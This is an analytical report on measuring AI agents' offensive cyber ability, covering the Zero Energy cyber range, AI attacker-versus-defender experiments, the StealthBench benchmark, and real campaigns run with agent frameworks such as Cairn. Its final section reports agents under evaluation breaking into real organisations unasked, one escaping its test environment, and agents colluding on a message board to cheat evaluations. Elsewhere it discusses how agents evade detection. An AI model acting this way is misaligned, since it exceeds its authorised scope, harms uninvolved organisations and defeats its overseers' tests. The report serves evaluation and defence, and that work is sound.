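Some intrusions go undetected, so they have no time to detection. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, describes an exercise in which its red team, a group authorised to play the attacker, targeted a federal agency. The team took full control of the agency's Windows domain and then moved into an outside organisation's systems. The defenders noticed nothing during the first phase. Leaving such cases out of an average detection time would make defenders look faster than they are and remove some of the most successful attacks from the data.

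Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they deal with it by survival analysis. For an agent, this means recording an undetected six-hour run as "not detected within six hours". Researchers could then test a benchmark with the standard regression for such data:

$$h(t \mid S) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta S}$$

Here $h$ is the rate at which defenders detect runs they have not yet noticed, $h_0$ is that rate at a score of zero, and $S$ is the configuration's benchmark score. If ten more points multiply the rate by 0.8, defenders are 20% less likely to detect the higher-scoring agent in any given minute. A $\beta$ near zero would mean that the score does not help predict evasion.

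### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, a 32-step office network, was AISI's best-known range for most of 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes it as simulating an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network". In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

The later Mythos checkpoint succeeded in six of ten runs, and the earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in three of ten. Ten runs each are too few to rank the later checkpoint above the other two, since the 95% interval is 26% to 88% for six successes and 7% to 65% for three. Finishing the range at all is better evidence of progress than the difference in success counts, because no publicly released model had done so before April.

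The Last Ones includes a deliberately planted route to the goal. A completed run is therefore good evidence that an agent can sustain a long operation, but weaker evidence that it could get through a company's network where nobody has made sure a route exists.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range to remove that guarantee. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI's technical report of 1 December 2026, describes a test of whether models can find and exploit an attack path that nobody planted, in a network whose design had passed a security review. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) carried out that review and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

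AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, which had also built the ranges for AISI's earlier research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises such ranges for sale, so the company benefits when ranges attract attention, though it has no obvious reason to favor a particular model.

The fictional company has separate corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, according to Help Net Security. Each model started on a machine with network access but no company login. Its only objective was to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password, and AISI gave it no hints.

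| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and it is the best evidence that the models were finding their own route.

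A perfect record still leaves room for failures. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs is $p^{12}$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p^{12} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore fail on this network about one time in five, and 12 straight successes would still not be very surprising. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the same bound is 76%. (The 72% given earlier is the lower end of a two-sided interval.) An infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run. If that run would otherwise have failed, the bound drops to 66%.

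These bounds apply to further runs on Zero Energy. For estimating the share of similar networks that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over, Zero Energy is a sample of one. One success in that sample gives a lower bound of 5% on the share, and more runs on the same range can't raise it.

The times add information to the success counts. Suppose a SOC took an average of 24 hours to detect and contain an intruder, with the same chance of doing so in every hour. An attack lasting $t$ hours would then have probability $e^{-t/24}$ of finishing before the SOC contained it. At their median times, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 53% chance of success and GPT-6 Astra 17%. Against a SOC that averaged four hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance would be 2%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that both models are equally noisy and that a defender would not slow them down. But they show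 how two models with the same perfect score could differ by a factor of three in their chance of success on a defended network.

### Departures from a real network

| Condition on Zero Energy | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Too high for an ordinary customer, about right for an attacker with an unrestricted model |
| Access to internal systems from the start | Too high for an attacker outside the network |
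| Endpoint protection, but no SOC or incident response | Too high |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials switched off | Too high |
| Software patches from before September 2026 | Too high for a company that patches quickly, but not for a slow one |
| Small, fully on-premises network without real users or old systems | Unclear |
| No internet access | Probably too low |
| No human help, and room for a better harness or bigger budget | Too low |

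Because of an error in a router's settings, the models started with access to protected internal services and did not first have to break into the machines that face outwards. AISI, as Mathur quotes it, calls this "a position of assumed compromise". The models still had to get from there to the administrator's credential without a login, but the results are not evidence that they could have got in from outside. The next version of Zero Energy will test both starting positions.

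The error does not make the test useless, though. AISI's own checks missed it, and real companies' networks also contain mistakes that no design review would reveal. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models either, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut available and still failed every time.

The missing SOC matters more. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks, which suggests that evasion, the ability a SOC would test, had hardly improved. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks that attacks like these would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. In the formula above, a short $T_{\text{detect}}$ doesn't protect a company whose $T_{\text{contain}}$ is several days.

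The effect of leaving out the cloud is harder to judge. AISI acknowledges that a fully on-premises network is unusual today, because most organisations rely on cloud identity providers and managed services. An agent that is good at attacking Windows servers may be worse at attacking these services. On the other hand, a real company has old systems it has forgotten about and employees who can be tricked, which give an intruder more ways in. A larger network also gives the intruder more places to search, as the broad version of the Wiz and Irregular experiment did.

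Safeguards protect against Zero Energy's results as long as attackers have no unrestricted model of similar ability. OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with stricter safeguards, and users must pass a separate check before using it for security work. But Haigh expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because AISI's reporting puts them four to six months behind the best models.

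AISI calls its results a minimum, writing that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". That is a reasonable claim about this network, since a better harness or a larger budget could have made the runs faster or cheaper. But the results are not a minimum for real attacks, because the conditions marked "too high" in the table could bring the success rate on a defended network well below 78%.

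### A failed forecast

AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but the models solved it on the first test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted by Engadget. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber progress repeatedly during the year, and that progress still exceeded them.

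The forecasters had built the range and seen every earlier model's results on AISI's tests, so few people were better placed to predict how long it would go unsolved. But they were forecasting for the network as designed, and the models attacked one with a router error. Repeating the test on the corrected network would show how much of the surprise came from the models rather than the router error. Even so, a government shouldn't assume it will have time to prepare before a model solves a range that its best testers consider hard.

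Zero Energy is saturated, but the two Astra models still differ on it by a factor of about 2.8 in time and 2.6 in cost. AISI will need those measures, or a harder range, to tell whether the next model is better.

Haigh's post for the NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), came out alongside the results. Help Net Security reports his view that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének, hogy megoldja az eddigi legnehezebb brit* (2026), the NCSC holds this view because Zero Energy is probably better protected than many real company networks.

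This inference is plausible, coming from people who see many real networks, but the test supplied only half of the support for it. The other half, a comparison of Zero Energy's defences with those of British companies, rests on the NCSC's experience. A company could have weaker passwords than Zero Energy and still pay an outside firm to watch its network at night. "Some share" is also a very cautious claim, since a handful of badly protected companies would make it true. Haigh advises treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date and removing unnecessary internet exposure. That advice makes sense whether the share is 2% or 40%, but an insurer would need to know the actual figure.

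### Ranges with active defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same network. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics. They ran each combination of hacking group and defender once on an enterprise network and once on a military one, for 20 experiments.

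The defender had 30 minutes alone to change passwords, tighten settings and clean up traces of earlier intrusions. The attacker then joined for about five and a half hours. The enterprise network had about 20 machines, and an intruder who broke into one could reach others fairly easily. Some of its security tools still had default passwords. The military network had about 15 machines, which belonged to two organisations and were in separate segments behind their own firewalls.

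| | Enterprise network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in the paper | Attacker won all 10 | Defender won 9, one draw |
| Machines lost with Opus 4.6 defending | 2 to 8, average 4.6 | None |
| Machines lost with alias2-mini defending | 6 to 12, average 9.8 | None in four runs, 2 in one |
| Runs detected, undetected, not measured | 7, 3, 0 | 6, 1, 3 |
| Time to detection, where measured | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 10 to 90 minutes |

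Opus 4.6, attacking with the same harness, thus won everywhere on one network and nowhere on the other. No single capability score for the model could have predicted both results, so an official would need to know which kind of network a score applied to.

The split is slightly less clear than reported, because two runs would be undecided if the paper's rule were applied strictly. The rule defines a compromise as control of the domain or at least three machines. One enterprise run counts as a win for the attacker, although he got only two machines, both firewalls, and the defender had kept him out of the rest. The attacker also got two machines in a military run, but it counts as a successful defence because he broke into them after the defender's session had ended.

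Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network determined the outcome, but they have only two networks, and these differ in more than layout. The preset passwords were on the enterprise network, and they name changing such passwords beforehand as the most effective thing any defender did. The defenders' contribution on the military network is also uncertain. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the enterprise network but 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take over the military one. An attacker on the military network would therefore probably have fallen well short of full control in a session of five and a half hours, even with nobody defending. Undefended runs of the same length would separate the two effects.

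### Detection and damage

Time to detection was a poor predictor of the result. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run where the defender lost the most machines (12, including its own). Detection times on the two networks overlap almost completely, although the attacker won on only one of them.

The seven enterprise runs with a detection time have a median of 35 minutes. If the three runs in which the defender never noticed the attacker are included, the median rises to between 49 minutes and two hours, so averaging only the detected runs would make the defenders look considerably better than they were. Whether a defender noticed the attacker at all may have mattered more than how quickly. With Opus 4.6 defending the enterprise network, the attacker took eight machines in the undetected run and an average of 3.8 in the four detected runs. With alias2-mini defending, the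 average was 10.5 machines in undetected runs and 9.3 in detected ones. Attackers took more machines when undetected, as one would expect, but three undetected runs are too few to establish the pattern.

The link is weak partly because the defenders often failed to contain what they had detected, or weakened their own defenses. In one run, a script meant to protect the Windows workstations left a password readable, and the attacker found it. In other runs, defenders locked themselves out of their own machines.

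In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attackers also gained control of the software that the defender used to manage its machines, and their commands then looked like ordinary administration. This makes SOC data less reliable as an outcome measure, because the most successful attacks may leave the most misleading records. Researchers should therefore keep a separate log that neither side can access.

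None of the attackers used conventional hiding methods, even when imitating groups known for stealth. Scanning the network or guessing passwords exposed most of the attackers that defenders noticed, although one defender on the military network missed more than 80,000 guesses. The detection times therefore apply to noisy intruders, and a quieter agent might go undetected for much longer. The defenders also had a head start, whereas real security teams don't know when to begin preparing.

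The paper declares no competing interests, but several of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the alias2-mini model and the harness that the two sides used. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks and sells such exercises. The paper claims that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6, which would be a strong selling point for a small model that customers can run on their own computers. But the attacker won every enterprise run and no military run, so these results could hardly have distinguished between any two defenders. In the enterprise runs, alias2-mini lost more than twice as many machines as Opus 4.6.

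### StealthBench

Dawson and Wood's StealthBench tests how visibly and carelessly an agent behaves, without putting a defender on the network. Its 14 small web tasks are based on 11 real incidents in which AI agents hunting for bugs found a genuine weakness but handled it badly. In one incident, an agent found a company's secret key and then copied it into a file that it uploaded to the company's own server. Each task has a careful way and a reckless way to reach the flag.

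The tasks cover six kinds of lapse: leaking credentials, destructive actions, setting off defences, leaving identifying marks, mixing private notes into reports, and unnecessary activity. Three language models review the full log of each run, and a majority vote determines whether the agent committed a serious lapse. The main measure is the safe success rate, the share of runs in which the agent solved the task without a serious lapse.

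Eight models produced 771 usable runs. They solved the task in 527 (68%) but did so safely in only 338 (44%).

| Model | Solved | Solved safely | Solved safely, all tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41% | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% |
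| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 34% |
| Trinity Large | 41% | 35% | 30% |

GLM 5.2 solved the most tasks, 103, but it also had the most runs, and it came third once the panel had judged its conduct. Kimi K3 had the highest solve rate, with 91 of 99. The order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 is 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 16 even if all the runs are independent.

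The last column gives each task equal weight because the number of runs per task varied. Dawson and Wood reran some tasks after technical errors, and the extra runs were unevenly spread. Claude Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the five tasks that it always solved safely, but only five to nine on each of the seven that it never did. This imbalance raises Opus's rate by nine points, although Dawson and Wood write that unequal numbers of runs don't inflate any model's score. Their claim would be true if each model had the same mix of tasks. With equal weights, Nemotron 3 Ultra moves up from fifth place to fourth and is five points behind the leader instead of 14.

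Dawson and Wood describe capability and stealth as largely independent. Among solved runs, the weakest solvers look the most careful, since the panel passed 85% of the solves by both Trinity Large and Nemotron 3 Ultra but only 57% of Kimi K3's. This may be partly due to which tasks each model could solve. Agents solved one task in 70% of runs but never safely, and solved another safely every time. A model that can solve only tasks like the second will look careful without having had much chance to be reckless. Comparing models task by task, on tasks they can all solve, would be fairer.

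The benchmark measures how agents behave by default, because the prompt doesn't mention stealth. A criminal would ask for stealth and might get quieter behaviour from the same model. The harness may also have caused some lapses. It stopped every command after 30 seconds, while some targets required agents to wait 60 seconds after sending too many requests.

The panel's accuracy is also uncertain. Each pair of judges agreed on 90% to 94% of runs, before correcting for chance. But the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were also among the eight models under test, and models can share mistakes. Dawson and Wood leave a comparison with human experts to future work.

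The verdicts are also based on the agent's log, not on data from EDR or other defensive software. The two sources could easily lead to different conclusions. Deleting a customer's data is a serious lapse, but it may set off no alert if the agent uses a valid account. An agent that commits no lapses could still trigger a detection rule on its first scan. Until someone runs the tasks on monitored machines, a safe success is evidence of good conduct but only indirect evidence of a low chance of detection.

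### Matching agent runs to alerts

AISI could get a first measurement of detection from Zero Energy without running the models again. If it kept the network and endpoint records of the 23 successful runs, it could replay them through a commercial SOC's detection software, mixed with several weeks of ordinary company traffic. Analysts who didn't know which days contained an attack would handle the resulting alerts as usual. Comparing when they detected each attack with when the agent reached the password would show how many of the 23 attacks a working SOC would have noticed before they succeeded.

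A replay can't measure containment, because a recorded attacker doesn't react when somebody isolates a machine. It would also provide little evidence about other networks. But it would take little effort, and AISI could include the failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether the stronger models were harder to notice or only better at breaking in. The same replay could test StealthBench's panel. If the judges read the agents' logs and marked the actions they considered noisy, those marks should match the alerts more often than chance.

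Testing containment requires live defenders. Human SOC teams could face the same agent on copies of one range, half of them segmented and half left open, with an undefended copy of each layout as a control. This would separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the defenders, which the 20 experiments could not do. It would be expensive, because a median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasts longer than an analyst's shift.

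## Records of attacks on real targets

Incident reports rarely include failed attacks, but in the second half of 2026 investigators found several attackers' servers open on the internet. The logs cover both failed and successful attacks on organisations that had never agreed to a test.

### Over a thousand projects

Most of these attackers used Cairn, an open-source program that its developer calls a general-purpose problem-solving engine. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), the operator enters a goal, and an AI model then reviews the facts it has confirmed so far, picks one action and carries it out. Cairn stores the result as a new fact, and the process repeats until the model decides it has reached the goal or runs out of options, or until the operator stops it.

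Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for exposed Cairn control panels and found about two dozen in malicious use, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. NorForge sorted the activity into three clusters, each probably the work of one person or group. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that the largest cluster, whose operator wrote in Chinese, accounted for 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects. From 25 September, this operator's agents attacked online shops, mainly in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agents worked from instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and aimed to run code on each shop's server and leave a way back in.

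Roughly one task in ten reached its goal. If that rate applies to all 1,139 projects and they were independent, the 95% interval is 8% to 12%. The true uncertainty is greater because, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), the 10% is an average over clusters with different tasks. By Reuters' counts, the Chinese-speaking operator breached over 100 companies out of more than 1,200 sites attempted, a similar rate of about 8%.

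A bigger problem is that the agent judges its own success. On the university network described earlier, only 15 of ARTEMIS's 22 submissions were valid. If the same share of Cairn's successes were real, its success rate would be about 7%. Some victims confirmed an intrusion. The appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the hack had hit a separate product-support site, and the farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions". Two smaller businesses also acknowledged being compromised. Most of the other companies in the data didn't reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker had taken, if any.

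Fagerland estimated the model fees for the whole campaign at $5,000, or about $50 per breach. NorForge's average cost per task, including failed and abandoned tasks, was about $5. With a success rate of 0.1, the formula for cost per success gives the same result, $c/p = 5/0.1 = 50$. These costs are estimated from token use and exclude the operator's time and servers, but they support Zhuo and colleagues' argument that attacks can be profitable even at a low success rate.

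### Ten breaches in 25 operations

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a smaller Cairn campaign. Help Net Security reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Seven targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three in defence and four in human rights or civil society. Unit 42 believes, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China.

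If there were exactly 19 organisations, the success rate per organisation is 10 out of 19, or 53%, with a 95% interval of 32% to 73%. Dividing 10 by 25 gives 40%, with an interval of 23% to 59%, but the 10 counts organisations and the 25 counts operations. If each operation also had only one target, between 10 and 16 operations succeeded, because each of the other nine organisations accounts for at least one failure.

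Adding the two campaigns together would give about 124 successes in 1,164 attempts, or 11%. NorForge's cluster supplies 98% of the attempts, so this figure is almost exactly NorForge's rate and would describe Unit 42's campaign poorly. The campaigns differ in nearly everything that could affect the result. NorForge's operator wanted to run code on a server, while Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or stolen data, which may be easier to achieve. One operator worked through hundreds of shops, while the other chose particular organisations and retried some after failing. They also used different AI models. The regression model described earlier would have a separate term for each of these differences, and two campaigns are far too few to estimate them.

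### What counts as an attempt

Other investigations give very different rates, partly because investigators counted different things.

Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes another open-source framework, ARTEX, which plans and runs attacks from a goal that the operator sets. The security company CrowdStrike reported that VAPOR PANDA, a group it links to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It confirmed that the intruders broke into nine of them and took further action once inside. This count leaves out break-ins with no confirmed further action, and CrowdStrike could check only where it had evidence, so the true number of breaches may be higher.

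Gambit Security used data from an attacker's server to reconstruct a campaign against online retailers. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, the attacker combined Cairn with two other open-source harnesses and compromised at least 27 companies, stealing over 600,000 unexpired card records. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, which relies on another news report, reports up to 100 targets in five days. If both figures refer to the same set of companies, at least 27% of the attacks succeeded.

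*Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Unit 42 investigation, published in July, of an operator who tried to break into more than 460 targets using both an AI agent and conventional methods. All the attacks led by the agent failed. In one of them, the agent looked for a weakness in a workflow program. A search engine for internet-connected systems listed 25,209 copies of the program in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40, and found three running a vulnerable version, but it could not exploit any of them. If it had broken into one, the success rate would have been 33% of the vulnerable systems, 2.5% of those probed, 1% of those sampled, or 0.004% of those listed.

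| Campaign | Attempts | Successes | Definition of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge, largest cluster | 1,139 projects | About one task in ten | Agent reached its goal | About 10% |
| Unit 42, August–September | 25 operations, at least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | Access or data taken | 40% or 53% |
| Gambit Security | Up to 100 companies | At least 27 | Company compromised | At least 27% |
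| CrowdStrike, ARTEX | More than 200 organisations | 9 | Confirmed activity after break-in | Under 4.5% |
| Unit 42, July report | More than 460 targets | 3 or 14, all manual | Data taken or commands run | 0.7% or 3% |
| Anthropic, GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | "Multiple" | Validated intrusion | At least 7% |

The July report has two rates because Unit 42 described 14 successful manual intrusions but later wrote that it could confirm only three. The only assumption behind the 7% for GTG-1002 is that "multiple" means at least two.

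### How much people did

In 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This is the case mentioned earlier in which a model did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers used Claude Code to divide each attack into tasks for sub-agents, such as scanning a network, checking credentials or extracting data. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, adds that Claude made mistakes that human operators had to correct. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* concludes that the operation wasn't quite autonomous. The share of the work a model does is a weak measure of its autonomy, because people can do only 10% of the work and still make every important decision.

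In several campaigns in 2026, the agents came closer to working from a goal alone. Amazon's threat-intelligence team investigated attacks on universities in East Asia that began on 8 September. Help Net Security reports that the operator gave Cairn's agents a list of addresses and the goal "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine). At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours failing to break into one server and other services around it. They then collected about 80 real usernames from public pages and spent over six hours trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations, again without success. Finally, they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical-imaging application. Within about 11 minutes of starting to examine the application, they could write files to its server.

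The operator then intervened for one session, gave the agents a connection into a second university's network and told them to attack other machines there. The campaign therefore involved two levels of autonomy, so a study would have to score each operation separately.

In the university case, a benchmark that stopped the agents after 20 hours would have recorded a complete failure. Successful attacks in NorForge's data took just under 23 hours on average, and one project lasted more than five days. Evaluators who use short limits to save money may miss such successes, although a longer limit is useful only if the agent keeps trying new approaches. Fagerland told Reuters about agents that kept trying after finding nothing wrong with a large company's main application. They searched for related systems, found a control panel with a subtle weakness, and after hours of trial and error reported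 that they could run commands on the server. In the previous year's Wiz and Irregular experiment, agents had done worse than a human at choosing where to look.

People still helped in some of these campaigns. One operation described by Unit 42 started with the target's gateway addresses and shared passwords, which someone must have gathered beforehand. A person also steered VAPOR PANDA's agents at important points. Earlier in 2026, TechInformed reported that AI still couldn't run reliable end-to-end attacks without humans. A 10% success rate isn't reliable, but it is enough for an attacker with 1,200 targets.

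Anthropic also gave the GTG-1002 campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups did. The campaign stood out because the attackers used an agent to coordinate the techniques, and MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for that. A risk estimate based on the number of techniques would have rated GTG-1002 too low. But Anthropic scored the campaign after investigating it, so the score doesn't show that the method can predict harm.

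### What defenders saw

CISA wrote that by November 2026 it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* reports. That description doesn't include a count, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

The agencies describe how the agents behave. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre calls the frameworks "fast and methodical" and expects them to run into decoys because they currently prioritise speed over stealth. CISA advises organisations to look for high-volume bursts of activity. This behaviour matches the more than 30,000 login attempts at the university and the noisy attackers in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues.

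Reported attack speeds vary widely. Help Net Security cites a Microsoft case in which an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. It also cites a Google case in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. These attacks started from, or quickly found, a working login, while the agents in NorForge's data spent most of a day looking for a way in. Early probing is also easy to overlook because public websites are constantly scanned by automated tools. A cyber range that starts the agent inside the network, as Zero Energy did, therefore tests the part of an attack that may be over before a person can react.

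Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, makes a similar point about containment. An alert may arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can take an hour. Amazon recommends automating responses to high-confidence alerts and having people review the outcomes instead of every action. Neither Roth's point nor Amazon's advice depends on knowing which AI model is attacking, and defenders' records seldom identify it.

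### The models and their benchmark scores

The attackers' own records do name models, and some of these models have published scores.

| Model | Use in the field | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 13 of Unit 42's 25 operations | 87% solved on StealthBench |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of the 25 | 86.4% on Cybench |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 of the 25 | 59% solved on StealthBench |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, probably | NorForge's largest cluster | 86.4% on Cybench for its predecessor |
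| Claude, version not identified | GTG-1002 | No version to match with a score |

The identification of the model in NorForge's case is based on the name of a software component, "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash", which Fagerland takes to mean that the operator ran DeepSeek's model inside Claude Code. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that it is very difficult to determine which models the attacker used.

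The comparison for NorForge's cluster looks terrible for the benchmark. Someone who had used 86.4% as the forecast for each of the 1,139 projects would have expected about 984 successes, and roughly 114 occurred. But a real shop, unlike a Cybench puzzle, may have no weakness that the agent could use. The field success rate is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{usable weakness}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{usable weakness})$$

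A benchmark of solvable puzzles can estimate only the agent's success rate on targets that have a usable weakness. If that rate were 86.4% for these shops too, a field rate of 10% would imply that about 12% of them had a usable weakness. If it were 20%, half of them would. Cairn's logs are consistent with both cases. The difference matters to defenders because a better agent would break into many more shops only if the rate were 20%. Professional testers could estimate how many shops had a usable weakness by examining, with the owners' permission, a random sample of those the agent didn't break into.

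The NorForge data also can't show whether higher scores go with more success, because the largest cluster apparently used a single configuration. Unit 42's campaign is more promising because the attackers ran three models in the same harness. Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused, so refusals would not distort the comparison, but the published figures don't break down the breaches by model.

Even a full breakdown by model would be weak evidence of which model is better. Suppose 7 of the 13 GLM operations succeeded, compared with 3 of the 12 DeepSeek ones. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. The choice of targets would also bias the comparison, because the attackers switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro for some targets that they had failed to breach with V4 Flash. Pro could therefore have the lower success rate even if it was the better model, like the firm's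 best agent in the earlier example.

To validate a benchmark against this campaign, researchers would need a chronological record of every operation, with its model, target, duration, token use and result. They would also need scores for all three models on the same benchmark, run in the attackers' version of Cairn. The scores in the table come from two benchmarks run in other harnesses, and the attackers had added exploitation skills that the public version of Cairn lacks.

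The attackers in the Unit 42 case may have roughly validated the models themselves. Unit 42 reported in July that the attacker had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, which it considers consistent with evaluating them. Help Net Security writes that the operators appear to have compared the models. Someone who tries several models on real targets learns which one works without knowing its benchmark score.

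### Sources of bias

Most of the cases that include failures came to light because of a mistake. NorForge and Amazon found Cairn panels that had no password. In Unit 42's July case, IT Brew reports that the agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, which let investigators read the attacker's settings and chat logs.

It isn't clear which way this biases the success rate. Careless attackers may be less skilled than others, which would make agents look weaker than they are when more skilled attackers use them. Or careless attackers may choose easier targets, which would make agents look stronger. Cisco Talos has collected many attackers' AI working files and found wide differences in sophistication within each type of activity, so a few exposed servers may not be typical.

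Decoy servers can collect records of attacks without relying on an attacker's mistake. According to The Hacker News, Amazon used them to capture the records of agents that were searching for AI providers' access keys. But a decoy is built to attract intruders, so the share of agents that get into one is almost useless for estimating their chances against other targets.

Victims' reports have a different bias. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $r_s$ the share of successful attacks that become known and $r_f$ the share of failed attacks that do. The success rate among known attacks is then

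$$p_{\text{known}} = \frac{p\,r_s}{p\,r_s + (1-p)\,r_f}$$

Suppose 10% of attacks succeed. If half of the successes but only 5% of the failures become known, 53% of the known attacks are successes. If defenders instead notice every failure but only a fifth of the successes, the figure is about 2%. Investigators usually don't know what fraction of successes ($r_s$) or failures ($r_f$) becomes known, so they can't correct for this bias.

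It can also be hard to tell whether an AI was directing an attack. Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, describes a self-spreading program found in more than 400 software packages in August 2026. The program contained many traces of AI tools and searched for AI companies' access keys, but fixed code determined all its actions. Counting every attack with AI traces as AI-directed would wrongly include this one. It could also miss attacks by real agents, because an agent that uses ordinary hacking tools may leave no sign that a model was directing the attack.

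Attackers' choices also affect the success rates. They pick targets they expect to breach or consider valuable, spend more on some than on others, and stop operations that look hopeless. An abandoned operation may count as a failure even if the agent would have succeeded an hour later. The field data can still help estimate how often current attackers succeed, but measuring how much the choice of model contributes would require random assignment.

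### Break-ins by agents under test

Some agents have broken into real organisations without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the agents had exchanged information on a message board. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of them unsuccessful, according to Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks*. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into an application on the internet.

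*UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents also took 19 unsanctioned actions during permissive AISI tests involving real external systems. Smaller evaluators have had similar incidents. While a researcher was benchmarking ARTEX, the agent escaped its test environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. WorkOS was slow to detect the intrusion.

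These incidents should be tabulated separately from criminal campaigns, because no attacker chose the victims and the evaluators decided how many agents to run. They are especially useful for validation because the evaluator knows the agent's exact configuration and benchmark score, and usually has a log of everything it did. Hardly anyone has all three for a criminal attack. The number of runs also matters, because nineteen unsanctioned actions could mean a serious problem in 100 runs or a rare one in 10,000, and one run may account for several of them. If laboratories published, for each configuration, the number of runs and the number that reached outside systems, researchers could compare those rates with the scores.

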